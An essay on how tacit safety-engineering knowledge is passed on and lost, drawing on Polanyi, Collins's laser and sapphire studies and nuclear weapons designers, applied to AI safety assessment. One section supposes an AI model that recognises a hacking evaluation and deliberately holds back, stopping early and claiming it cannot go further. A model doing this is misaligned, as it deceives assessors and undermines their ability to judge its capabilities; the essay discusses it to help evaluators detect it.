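# How tacit safety-engineering knowledge is passed on and lost, and how this affects AI safety

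## What tacit knowledge and assurance judgement are

Tacit knowledge is knowledge or skill that people pass on through personal contact and that nobody has fully written down, or perhaps could. The physical chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea in the mid-twentieth century, and sociologists later used it to explain why one laboratory can get an experiment to work while another with the same instructions cannot. Safety engineering, the discipline of keeping systems such as aircraft, reactors and railways from hurting people, also relies on it. Experienced engineers know which faults to worry about and which good test results to distrust, and they learned much of this by working alongside someone who already knew. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now have to make the same kinds of judgement in a field with a much shorter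 history.

In safety engineering, a hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as a lift being able to move while its doors are open. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity. No complex system is free of risk, so engineers aim for one that is acceptably safe, and someone has to decide what is acceptable and to whom. Assurance is the work of establishing justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe. In many industries, that work ends in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting.

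The safety case for the lift might claim that the car cannot move with its doors open. Its evidence might be ten thousand trials of the interlock, the switch that cuts power to the motor. The argument then has to give reasons to think that the trials cover the conditions the lift will meet. Trials in a clean laboratory are weak evidence about a lift on a building site, where dust gets into the switch. Even a careful safety case can be wrong, because the evidence is never complete and the reasoning is not a mathematical proof. A person therefore has to decide whether the case is good enough. That decision requires assurance judgement, which is the practical ability to tell which hazards matter, what evidence counts and when confidence is justified. How much of this ability an engineer could pass on in writing depends on what kind of knowledge it is.

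### Knowing more than one can tell

*Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from bodily skills. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how, and she may even have an entirely wrong theory of how she does it. Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two ways of knowing a thing. We know something focally when we attend to it, and subsidiarily when we rely on it to attend to something else, as a batsman relies on his bat while he watches the ball. People can usually describe what they attend to, but they often can't list what they rely on. If they turn their attention to what they rely on, their performance suffers, as when a batsman looks at his bat and misses the stroke.

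Recognition works the same way, and Polanyi's examples of it are closer to assurance. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but he thought the list was useless to a student who had not learnt to apply it to patients. British police at the time assembled likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 facial features, but the composite was still only one clue among others. A witness can pick out the right chin and eyes and still not convey what lets her recognise the man.

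*The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) gives a rule for staying upright on a bicycle. A rider moving at speed v and tipping at an angle α must steer towards the side she is falling to, along a curve whose radius r is proportional to v²/α, so she must turn more tightly the slower she goes or the further she tips. Knowing this rule does not teach anyone to ride. Polanyi thought a driving manual more useful, because a beginner can try out its instructions at the wheel, but as she improves she stops thinking about the text and relies on skill instead. From such cases he drew the sweeping conclusion that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable", since every instruction needs a reader who already has some ability to apply it.

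### Unsayable or merely unsaid

The phrase "cannot tell" is ambiguous. Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, asks whether it means that people cannot put everything they know into words at one time, or that some of it can never be put into words. The answer matters to an organisation about to lose its senior engineers. If the engineers can eventually put all their knowledge into words, the organisation can interview them before they retire. But if they can't, newcomers will need to learn the rest by working beside them while they are still there.

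The economists Cowan, David and Foray argued that much of what researchers call tacit knowledge either is already in writing or could be articulated but has not been. As Kimble recounts in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, they distinguished articulated and not-yet-articulated knowledge from knowledge that is truly inarticulable, which they set aside as "not very interesting". A team of scientists, for example, may know its reference works so well that nobody opens them, and a visitor wrongly concludes that the team relies on intuition. On the economists' view, whether to write down knowledge that has not yet been articulated is a question of cost and benefit.

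Kimble doubts that the line is so easy to draw. Written knowledge needs a codebook, a shared key that gives its terms their meaning, and if the codebook also needs explaining, the explanations either become circular or never end. Writing down only what is easy to put into words is also risky. In its early attempts at knowledge management, Xerox recorded how it thought its work should be done and ignored the knowledge people had gained in practice, which later proved vital.

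The philosophers Neil Gascoigne and Tim Thornton take a middle position. According to a review of their book *Tacit Knowledge* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they hold that nobody can turn tacit knowledge into rules that work in every context, but that a practitioner can still articulate it on the spot by demonstrating what to do in that situation. The reviewer, a follower of Polanyi, replies that they reverse Polanyi's view by treating explicit knowledge as the standard that tacit knowledge must meet, whereas Polanyi thought that explicit statements with no tacit root would not be knowledge at all.

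The middle position seems the most useful for safety work. A senior reviewer can often point to the worrying line in a test log long before she could state a rule for finding others, but this only helps a junior colleague who is looking at the same log. The economists are also right that an expert's failure to explain herself when asked does not prove that no explanation exists.

### Collins's kinds of tacit knowledge

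To explain more exactly why things go untold, the sociologist Harry Collins (2000) listed five kinds of knowledge that personal contact can pass on. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, where the list appears, studies why Western laboratories took some twenty years to repeat a Russian measurement. Collins was writing about laboratory physics, and the safety-engineering examples beside his definitions here are invented.

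1. Concealed knowledge is what an expert keeps back as a trick of the trade, or what a journal has no room to print. A supplier's engineers know that their valve sticks after a month of disuse, and leave this out of a manual that competitors will read.
2. Mismatched salience arises when a procedure has countless variables and two parties attend to different ones, so that the expert does not think to mention something and the learner does not think to ask. A team reports its brake trials without the track temperature, which hardly varies where they work, and a team in a colder country repeats the trials without wondering about it.
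3. Ostensive knowledge is what people can convey by showing or pointing but not by words, diagrams or photographs. An inspector puts a finger on one patch of fine cracks in a weld and then on another, and the apprentice sees which is dangerous, though the handbook's description fits both.
4. Unrecognised knowledge is a habit that matters without the expert realising it, and that the learner copies without realising it either. Operators at a plant always let a pump run for a minute before taking a reading, and none of them knows that the delay clears trapped air which would make a faulty pump look healthy.
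5. Uncognizable knowledge is ability of the kind that people have in their native language, which they speak acceptably without knowing how. A veteran reviewer hears a design team answer a question and can tell that they have never thought about that failure, but not what gave them away.

Thornton challenges the fourth kind, doubting that a copied habit counts as knowledge if nobody involved knows that it matters. Even if it isn't knowledge, a plant that drops the habit loses the protection it provided.

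Collins also described how difficult procedures become routine, which happens only partly through writing them down. People who keep talking to each other eventually mention what had seemed too obvious to say. As science advances, researchers discover why an old habit worked. A skill can also spread through a whole community while remaining tacit, as a language does, or an engineer can build the procedure into a device that anyone can switch on. An automated test suite for AI models is arguably such a device, since a newcomer can run it without knowing why its builders chose its settings.

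Collins later replaced the five kinds with three, and in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* he admits that his earlier writings had conflated the three. Relational tacit knowledge is tacit only because people keep secrets or do not realise what others need to hear. They can write it down, at least a bit at a time. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the workings of the body and brain, as in cycling, and scientists could in principle describe it, even if no rider could use the description. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society or group and consists of knowing what counts as right there. Collins sees no way to make this kind explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that some genius might find one tomorrow.

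He stresses that the three usually occur together and feel alike to the person who has them. In his example, a machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. Deciding that a system is "acceptably safe" looks like the same kind of judgement. A regulator can write down a limit, such as one fatal failure in so many million hours, and whether a system meets it is then a factual matter. But it takes judgement to choose the limit, and to decide whether it still makes sense for a system that nobody had in mind when they chose it.

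Thornton objects to the whole scheme. On Collins's account, a robot that balances a bicycle by Polanyi's formula makes cycling less tacit, even for human riders who will never use the formula. Thornton thinks this confuses a task with a person's knowledge of how to do it. The objection also applies to safety teams, because knowledge that could in principle be written down doesn't help a new assessor if nobody has written it down, or if she cannot yet apply what they wrote.

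### Doing the work and talking about it

An assessor rarely builds the system she assesses, so it matters how much she can understand from outside. Collins distinguishes contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk competently with its specialists without being able to do the work. In his 2004 paper, *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, he separates interactional expertise from formal knowledge and practical skill, and argues that a person can learn a community's language without sharing its members' bodily experience. Interactional expertise is still largely tacit, and people acquire it through long conversation with specialists rather than from reading alone.

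Collins tested the idea on himself after about two decades among gravitational-wave physicists. Physicists in the field set questions, and he and a physicist answered them by email without looking anything up. According to the blog post *faking versus making*, the other physicists who judged the answers failed to identify Collins, a sociologist who lacked the mathematics to do the physics. The post also asks how sharp the line between faking and making is, and where it leaves the head of a laboratory who has not run an experiment for ten years. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, goes further and argues that thorough immersion in a group's language can largely stand in for practice.

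That would be good news for independent assessors, but the email test supports only part of the claim. The judges compared answers to questions that physicists had thought to ask. An assessor also needs to notice flaws that nobody has mentioned, and someone who has never run the equipment may be worse at this even if she can discuss the work flawlessly.

### A clean evaluation result

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new AI model could break into a company's computer network without human help. Testers build a practice network, give the model an attacker's tools and run 100 attempts. None succeeds, and nothing else in the records looks dangerous. An assessor could explain this result in three ways. The model may lack the capability. It may have the capability but have needed better instructions or more time than the test gave it. Or it may have recognised the test and held back.

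All three possibilities predict the same 100 failures, so the count alone does not show which is correct. It is evidence against a fourth possibility, that the model is capable, the test was adequate and the model was really trying.

Some of what follows is arithmetic. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. At p = 3% that chance is just under 5%, so the testers can say with about 95% confidence that the success rate is below roughly 3%. This is less comforting than it sounds. A true rate of 1% would produce 100 straight failures more than a third of the time, and an attacker with 300 tries at that rate would get in at least once with a probability of about 95%. The calculation also describes only this model, with these instructions, in this practice network. A checklist can hold the formula and a good deal more:

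| Explanation | What a checklist can ask | What it leaves to the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the capability | Does it fail easier versions too? Do its attempts break down at the same step? | Whether that step is a real barrier or one that a small change would remove |
| The test was weak | Did the model have the tools, time and number of tries an attacker would have? Can a skilled person solve the task in the same set-up? | How much effort to draw out the capability is enough, and which untried variation matters most |
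| The model recognised the test | Did testers search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested? Did they repeat the task in a more realistic setting? | Whether the setting would look real to this model, and how much its silence on the subject is worth |

The entries in the middle column are useful. Many of them probably began as relational tacit knowledge, things one tester knew to check and another did not until somebody mentioned them.

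The right-hand column is harder to shrink. If the model reached the last machine in the network in eleven of the 100 attempts, stopped, and reported that it could go no further, an assessor who has read hundreds of such records may find those endings odd. In her experience, models that are truly stuck usually try things haphazardly first. She can show a colleague the eleven records beside some ordinary failures, and the next edition of the checklist can include an instruction to look for attempts that stop early, but that instruction will not help testers recognise which early stops are odd. A longer checklist would meet a difficulty that Collins takes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, in a sentence Thornton quotes: "Rules can never contain all the rules for their own application." Somebody also has to decide how much remaining doubt is acceptable before release, which is more like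 the baker's judgement of the loaf than the arithmetic.

The claim that AI assessors rely on this kind of tacit knowledge is an inference by analogy from physics and medicine. The analogy with medicine is weakened by the fact that assessors may get less feedback than doctors. Polanyi's diagnostician improves with practice, and she gets some evidence of whether she was right when her patients recover or get worse. An assessor who wrongly clears a model that held back may not find out for a long time, if ever. Her sense that eleven records look odd could be real skill or a habit that no outcome has ever corrected. She can test it by asking for the eleven attempts to be rerun from the point where the model stopped, with a hint about the next step. If the model then gets in easily, lack of capability becomes a poor explanation for those failures. If it still fails, she has learnt less, because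 a model that was holding back could also ignore the hint.

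## What the laser and sapphire studies showed

Physicists who copy a device badly usually find out, because it doesn't work. This feedback, which AI assessors often lack, let Collins study how a skill moves between groups by looking at who succeeded. In the early 1970s he followed laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser. In the late 1990s he followed a group in Glasgow trying to repeat a Russian measurement on sapphire, and he drew up his five kinds of tacit knowledge during this second study.

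### Seven laboratories and a laser

Physicists in the late 1960s wanted to run gas lasers at higher pressure, which gives more power. But an electric current through high-pressure gas tends to collapse into an arc, like a small lightning bolt, instead of spreading evenly. The transversely excited atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser, avoids this by sending the current across the line of the beam in pulses too short for an arc to form. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one early in 1968 and announced it two years later, once the work was declassified. The device was fairly small and cheap; the equipment cost perhaps £500 to £2,000. Anybody who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

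Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how that ability reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he located seven British laboratories, two government and five university, that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He used snowball sampling, asking each laboratory for the names of others doing the same work. This method can miss people who have no contacts, a serious risk in a study of what contacts do. So he also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, checked applications to the Science Research Council, and searched for papers citing the original articles. These checks found three, four and one laboratories respectively, all of which he already had. He interviewed people and toured the apparatus at all seven, and later interviewed people at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had come.

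Collins judged whether the skill had been passed on by whether the laser worked. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), he recalled that a working laser produced an infrared beam strong enough to make the laboratory wall smoke. He could therefore compare people who had a working laser with people whose device only looked like one. In the interview *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (Fetz and Collins, 2018), he called the outcome "a very clean result": everyone with a working laser had spent time with others who had one, and those whose lasers failed had not.

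Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. A British group that started too late to be in his sample built what looked to them like an exact copy of a laser that worked elsewhere. Theirs did not work, they could not see why, and they gave up. Most British scientists had first heard of the laser from a short note in *New Scientist*, but they learned to build it through visits, telephone calls and moves between laboratories. Collins mapped twelve links that had carried useful information. Four involved somebody moving for a long period, for example as a visiting fellow or a student on placement.

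The 1974 paper complicates Collins's later recollection, because it shows that contact often failed too. People came home from a successful laboratory, built a laser that didn't work, and had to telephone or go back. Their hosts could not fully explain how to make it work, since they did not fully understand the device themselves. One scientist who had worked on the more advanced version told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how it worked.

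### What the instructions left out

The advanced version needed two electrodes with a curved surface known as a Rogowski profile. The source laboratory supplied the equations for the curve and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory found the machining impossible. Another British laboratory cut the shapes roughly, using templates and a file, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked well. Collins estimated that talking to each other could have saved the laboratories perhaps six months and £2,000.

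The copiers had a correct formula but took it too seriously. They lacked a sense of which instructions mattered. A safety assessor needs the same sense to decide which departures from a long list of requirements are harmless.

The builders had the opposite problem with inductance, the tendency of a circuit to resist a sudden change in current. Too much of it spoils a laser that depends on very short pulses. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that only his previous experience had let him see why another laboratory's laser worked. It depended on the inductance of the transformer, which people at the time thought insignificant. Collins told Physics Today that the trouble was in a different component, the lead between a large capacitor and the top electrode. Anyone who had visited a working laser would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, but someone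 working from a circuit diagram would naturally stand the heavy capacitor on the bench, making the lead too long. The diagram was accurate, but circuit diagrams don't show the distances between components.

The two accounts may describe different lasers, or Collins may be remembering a simplified version of the story after almost fifty years. In both accounts, a builder could follow the written design and still get a decisive detail wrong.

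Every laboratory that served as a source had its own working laser. Collins heard of two failed attempts to learn from a middleman who "had all the particulars" but had never built the device. Two reports are weak evidence, and the middlemen's information may have been as incomplete as the published articles. If the finding holds, though, someone with interactional expertise, who can discuss a technique fluently, may still be unable to teach it.

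### Answering questions without volunteering anything

Other people withheld some of the knowledge the learners lacked. Nobody reported being refused a visit outright, and scientists at nearly every laboratory told Collins that anyone could look around at any time. But some hosts demonstrated only part of the apparatus, and others answered visitors' questions without volunteering anything more. One scientist said he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth".

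This tactic works because a visitor can only ask about things he already suspects are important. If it has not occurred to him that the transformer might matter, his host can answer every question honestly without revealing the one fact he needs. The visitor also can't tell whether his host is holding something back or has never thought about it. Collins got people to admit to the tactic only by probing them on technical details. It probably helped that he was not a competitor, since one laboratory let him see apparatus that it had hidden from a visiting physicist.

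The result was a star-shaped network. Grimbledon, Collins's name for a government defence laboratory well ahead of the others, was at the centre, and the remaining British laboratories hardly helped each other. In eight of the fifteen possible pairs among the six, the laboratories did not know of each other's interest in the laser. But this does not explain much of the lack of help, because Grimbledon could have given any of them the full list, and they seem not to have made a priority of asking. Some learned about the others from Collins's interviews, and still no new contacts followed. He later deliberately told one laboratory about useful progress at another, again without effect.

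The six had also not got everything they needed from Grimbledon. The trouble with the electrodes shows that they could have learned from each other, and Grimbledon was finding the stream of enquiries a burden. Some latecomers did approach less advanced laboratories, but their hosts were not fully open with them.

Collins's main explanation is competition. One university had lost a grant application because its project looked too much like another university's. More often, laboratories had a vague fear that a larger one might pick up their ideas and develop them faster. Grimbledon had the most to teach and risked the least by teaching it, because its lead and resources meant the universities could not threaten its prestige. Personal ties then affected who gained access. Six of the twelve links grew out of earlier exchanges on other subjects, and five more depended on direct or indirect acquaintance,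 in one case through a man who had been best man at a wedding. The remaining link began with only a letter and looked fragile until student placements strengthened it.

### The sapphire that would not ring

The sapphire case removes some of these complications, because the people with the skill eventually came and taught it. Physicists building detectors for gravitational waves wanted mirrors made of a material that, once struck, rings for a very long time. They measure this with the quality factor, or Q. For a vibration of frequency f,

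Q = πfτ,

where τ is the time the vibration takes to shrink to about 37% of its starting size. A team at Moscow State University led by Vladimir Braginsky had been reporting values of up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire for about twenty years. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match this, and until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had got above about 5 × 10⁷. The samples vibrated around 40,000 times a second, so the Russian figure corresponds to a τ of about 53 minutes, and the best Western figure to less than seven.

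To make the measurement, an experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it vibrating with an electric field, and uses a laser to watch the vibration die away. Energy escapes through the thread, the clamp and the remaining gas as well as inside the crystal, and these losses add:

1/Q(measured) = 1/Q(crystal) + 1/Q(everything else).

If a crystal as good as Moscow's best showed a quality factor of only 5 × 10⁷ in a Western laboratory, seven-eighths of the energy loss was occurring outside the crystal.

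Mistakes in this experiment therefore nearly always make the result too low. Collins points out that there are many more ways to damp a crystal by accident than to keep it ringing, although faking a high result would be easy. One credible high value can therefore outweigh many low ones. Tests of what an AI model can do are only analogous, but they too have more accidents that lower the score, such as poor instructions or too little time, than accidents that raise it.

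Western physicists still had reasons for doubt. The Russians had first worked on sapphire for missile guidance, and they let others believe they might have special military crystals. Scientists abroad found it hard to judge the standing of Russian research groups. Braginsky was well known, and the respected American theorist Kip Thorne, of Caltech, supported him, but an earlier result from the Moscow group had led to a public dispute that was never fully settled.

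Members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and soon afterwards a Russian experimenter, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group worked on it for three weeks, trying twenty suspensions. The best Q they measured was about 2 × 10⁷. When they wrote to Checkhov, he looked in the Moscow notebooks and replied that the piece was not as good as he had told them.

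He came back in the summer of 1999 with another piece of sapphire. He and the Glasgow group spent about ninety hours in the laboratory in one week, and in mid-June they measured a Q above 10⁸, the first such measurement in the West, though well short of Moscow's highest figure. They got a similar result with American-grown sapphire, which is good evidence that the Russians' success did not depend on special crystals. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

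Much of what the group learned from Checkhov was about how to spend their time. They had been pumping air out of the chamber for two and a half hours before each run. He pumped for half as long and accepted a poorer vacuum until the final measurement. He hung the crystal on fine Chinese silk instead of the steel piano wire they had used, and he kept the thread very short so that it was less likely to vibrate with the crystal and drain its energy. When several runs in a morning gave the same Q, the Glasgow physicists had been inclined to accept it as the crystal's true value, but Checkhov would go on making tiny adjustments for days before he believed it.

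The silk thread needed a little grease where it touched the crystal. One way to apply it was to run the thread across the bridge of the nose or behind an ear. The group found that some people's skin was too dry for this, and began recording in the laboratory notebook whose grease was on which thread.

### Trust before there was a result

The Glasgow group believed the Russian figure within days of arriving in Moscow, although they had not seen the Russians measure a high Q and would not measure one themselves for about a year. They kept believing it through months of failure and despite Checkhov's awkward message about the crystal. Collins remarks that in research on the paranormal, people would take such a sequence of events as close to disproof.

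Collins pressed the group's leader, whom he calls Donald, to say where this confidence came from. Donald first cited character, saying that after a week of working with someone "you either trust them or you don't". He then gave a better reason, which was that Checkhov had correctly predicted whether small changes would improve the reading or make it worse. Those predictions are evidence that Checkhov understood the apparatus, but they are weaker evidence for a number he measured in another country with nobody from Glasgow watching.

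Trust mattered because it determined how long people kept trying. A group that thinks a measurement should take an afternoon will conclude after a week of failed attempts that the claim is false. The Glasgow physicists learned from Checkhov that this measurement was hard and remained so even for experts, so their own failures were weak evidence about whether he was right. A physicist who used to build helium–neon lasers similarly told Collins that getting one started took so much patience that nobody would persist without knowing it could work.

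In a short summary of the study, Collins calls trust "an essential pre-requisite" for passing on tacit knowledge. One case cannot establish that, and in this case the trusted people turned out to be right. A visitor to a careful, likeable laboratory that was mistaken might come home equally convinced. Misplaced trust would have wasted some months of effort in Glasgow, but it matters more in safety work, where an assessor who takes on a colleague's confidence along with her skill may approve something dangerous.

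### What a failed copy proves

A copy made from a written description can fail for any of the reasons on Collins's list, from a detail deliberately left out to something nobody can put into words. So the failure alone does not show that the missing knowledge was tacit in any deep sense.

Withholding of information is a good explanation for why people failed to build lasers from the early papers. Collins reported in 1974 that scientists had written these papers to claim priority and little else, and some of his respondents thought the papers would mislead a builder more than help. A member of the Canadian laboratory said openly that an article contains "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". By 2021 Collins was describing the journals as having held "very good information". If that were true of the articles people had tried to use, their failures would be much stronger evidence for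 tacit knowledge. His 1974 account deserves more weight because he wrote it at the time, and it is less favourable to his thesis.

Collins did mention one article that could have provided a fair test. It included scale drawings, photographs, part numbers and instructions for making a special cutting tool. An American university laboratory that set out to build a laser from it began by telephoning the authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct. Collins did not yet know whether the attempt had worked. The call can support either side, since it shows that the readers needed something beyond the text but also that a few spoken words might supply it.

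Most of the missing laser knowledge was easy to state once somebody had noticed it, for example "keep the lead short" or "the electrodes need not be exact". This fits the philosopher Larry Laudan's objection that if scientists really use a method, it must be possible in principle to describe it. The objection appears in *The Trouble with ‘Tacit Knowledge’*, which calls the notion of tacit knowledge "a conceptual muddle". In Collins's later terms, the laser knowledge was largely relational. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, argues that this category shows how ambiguous the line between tacit and explicit knowledge is.

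The short leads were also Thornton's example when he doubted that a copied habit counts as knowledge. Whether or not it does, visitors picked up something useful that was not in the papers.

Collins had not designed the study to separate secrets and oversights from knowledge that nobody could write down. He told Fetz that he had thought of laser building as something like learning a language, and that he first heard of tacit knowledge when a referee read his paper and suggested the term.

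The sapphire case is better evidence that some of the knowledge is hard to write down, because the Moscow team had already published much of it. Their book mentioned the need for a fatty film, with pork fat as an example, and included a diagram of a very short suspension, though a reader could easily take the drawing as schematic. Readers could not learn from it how much grease to use or how much care to take with the clamp. One of the experimenters told Collins that "there's a feel for what's enough". But he was explaining a reading that had already come out slightly low, so the remark does not show that he could have predicted it. Collins also did not report any attempt to weigh the grease or to photograph good and bad threads side by side, which might have turned part of that feel into instructions.

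Checkhov also supplied silk and crystals during the visits, and his presence got the Glasgow group to work through a very long week. Some of their success may therefore have come from better materials and more hours rather than from skill he passed on. An Australian group briefly reported that it had independently repeated the Russian result in July 1999, using tungsten wire. This suggests that personal contact was probably not the only way to get the result, although the Australians did know that others claimed it could be done.

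The two studies are strong evidence that written accounts of a new technique are usually incomplete and that working beside someone who has mastered it often fills the gaps. They are weaker evidence that the gaps could never be filled in writing. An organisation about to lose its experts may therefore need not only to interview them or have newcomers work beside them, but also to change the incentives of any who are keeping what they know to themselves.

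This reasoning also depends on being able to tell who succeeded. When Collins tried to extend his method to gravitational-wave detectors in 1972, he could not tell which ones worked, because physicists were still arguing about whether a good detector should detect anything. He called this problem the experimenters' regress. Experimenters need to know the right result to judge whether an experiment was done properly, but they need a properly done experiment to find the right result. Pinch (2013), in *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, sees a tension between the realism behind Collins's idea of tacit knowledge and the constructivism in his other work. A working laser shows, for practical purposes, that its builder succeeded, but an assessor who has just approved a system usually has no comparable evidence that the approval was right.

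## What happens to expert judgement when practice stops

American nuclear weapons designers used to have clearer evidence than most assessors do. They predicted how a weapon would perform, detonated it under the Nevada desert and compared the result with the prediction. There was seldom any dispute about whether a test had failed, though they could argue about why. Testing stopped in September 1992, and a moratorium passed by Congress took effect the next month. The laboratories had lost their main way of checking their assurance judgements, but they still had to certify every year that the remaining weapons were safe and would work, as the anthropologist Laura McNamara describes (McNamara (2002), in *Representing Time*).

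### The argument for uninvention

In a 1995 article reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi challenged the common view that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented because the physics is widely published. They accepted that written knowledge would survive a halt in weapons design, barring a social catastrophe. But if building a weapon also takes tacit knowledge, a long enough halt, perhaps two generations, would leave nobody to pass it on. A later government with all the old documents could still build weapons, but it would have to repeat much of the original work of invention.

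Part of the evidence comes from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised a colleague not to join because he thought the work would be easy once there was enough nuclear material. The first staffing plan was for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff had grown to about 3,000, largely because practical tasks that had looked simple turned out to be difficult.

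The spread of nuclear weapons to other countries is a better test because two of the later programmes began by trying to copy the American design. The Soviet team had a detailed diagram and description from the spy Klaus Fuchs but no contact with the Americans, and it took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Britain had people who had worked at Los Alamos and wrote a manual from memory, but they took five years and ended up with a different design. If documents were enough, copying should have been much faster than inventing.

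However, these comparisons exaggerate the role of tacit knowledge. Both countries also had to produce the nuclear material, one of them in an economy wrecked by war, and the British programme struggled to get skilled staff released from other work. Other countries' first tests also all seem to have succeeded, which MacKenzie and Spinardi concede is evidence against a strong version of their view. Livermore, the second American laboratory, had the worst early record, even though its cleared staff could read everything Los Alamos had written. Its first two tests failed in 1953, and it had no success until 1955. But Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos, so its failures may reflect ambition as much as inexperience.

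This history is also imperfect evidence for the conclusion, because it concerns newcomers acquiring a skill, whereas uninvention is about an established group losing one. MacKenzie and Spinardi caution that the group's successors would know the task was possible and could draw on related skills from civil nuclear power and other industries.

### What the designers knew

The rest of the evidence came from interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories. Designers predicted a weapon's performance with computer programs, known as codes, of up to a million lines. The interviewees insisted that the codes were only approximations. Designers adjusted the codes to fit past tests, and thought a prediction pretty good if the measured energy came within 25% of it. Several models could fit the same test, and one of them might be badly wrong in untested conditions. Much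 of a designer's judgement lay in knowing which parts of a code to trust. One designer tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic".

Designers also made more mundane judgements, such as which manufacturing defects mattered. Parts got nicked and scratched in the factories, and throwing away every damaged one would have cost too much, so the factories reported the defects to the designers. In the late 1980s, Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each weapon system.

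A new nuclear weapons designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. Interviewees estimated that the United States had between fifty and seventy experienced designers in the late 1980s. Mackenzie and Spinardi's 1995 newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* put the number at a few dozen at most, and falling fast.

Some rough arithmetic shows how quickly such a group can lose its experience. Suppose a laboratory has sixty designers, spread evenly across thirty-year careers, and full training takes ten years of testing. When the tests stop, forty designers are fully trained. The two most senior retire each year. After ten years, twenty of the forty remain, and after twenty years none do, although a third of the staff can still remember a test. The laboratory can keep its headcount at sixty by hiring, so the loss would not show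 in its staff numbers. Real laboratories can slow the loss by asking people to stay on or bringing them back as consultants.

### Confidence without tests

The designers worried less about having too few successors than about having successors who trusted the codes without knowing where they failed. They had seen something similar during the three-year voluntary halt to testing that began in 1958, when people came to rely more on the codes and to believe them more. Some senior staff left towards the end, and one interviewee recalled that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left." When testing resumed, a test commissioned to study ageing showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated its effects, which cast doubt on many of the weapons in the stockpile.

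Three years is much too short for a skill to be lost, and most of the experts were still there. So the episode is better evidence that people grow more confident when nothing can contradict them than that tacit knowledge had disappeared.

Incentives could make this worse. When Los Alamos brought together 22 leading current and retired staff in 1993, one predicted "no shortage of people who are willing to certify untested weapons," especially if the designs were their own or they wanted to please someone in Washington. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?*, Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who began fieldwork at Livermore in 1987, recounts a similar warning he heard from a senior designer in 1995. The designer compared an inexperienced colleague with a code to a drunk driver who wrongly trusts his own judgement.

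These witnesses had something to gain from being believed. The laboratories had been campaigning against a test ban, and MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest treating some of the testimony sceptically. Gusterson notes that within a decade Livermore went from insisting that testing was essential to saying that it was not. At a meeting in 1993, one laboratory director offered to keep the weapons reliable without tests if the laboratories received the same resources as before. The programme that followed, called stockpile stewardship, combined computer simulation with experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion. Its budget began at $4.5 billion a year and later grew to more than $8 billion. The laboratories' earlier and later claims both suited their budgets, so neither is much evidence of whether judgement would survive without testing. The 1958 halt is stronger evidence, because a test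 contradicted what people had come to believe.

### Knowledge that changed form

MacKenzie and Spinardi focused on what weapons designers might lose after testing stopped. But people in many specialties held knowledge about weapons, and some of that knowledge could change form rather than disappear.

A test ban does not affect every specialty equally. A single test needed theoretical and experimental physicists, materials experts, several kinds of engineer, machinists and technicians. Machinists were less vulnerable because they can measure a finished part without detonating anything, and other industries train them too. The physicists who designed instruments to record underground explosions were among the most vulnerable. *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (McNamara, 2006), a study based on six years at Los Alamos, found that the average age of technical staff in the physicists' division was 49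 by 2000. One of the division's groups had lost most of its members to retirement in four years. MacKenzie and Spinardi's count of designers covers one vulnerable specialty but misses others that were in much less danger.

Stockpile surveillance, the inspection of stored weapons for signs of ageing, became more important once testing ended. McNamara quotes a former director of Los Alamos as saying that the laboratories used to design, test and produce weapons and now worked by "surveillance-evaluation-response". During the Cold War the laboratories usually replaced a weapon after fifteen to twenty years, often before its age raised hard questions. Once the replacements stopped, the people who had to answer those questions gained experience of old weapons that earlier generations had needed less.

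The end of testing also threatened transactional knowledge, which is knowing how to negotiate technical decisions between groups with different expertise. McNamara describes preparing for a test as continuous negotiation among specialists, so each test gave them practice. In *TRUTH is Generated HERE*, she argues that the laboratories' real challenge after 1992 was to find a new way for people from different disciplines to work together.

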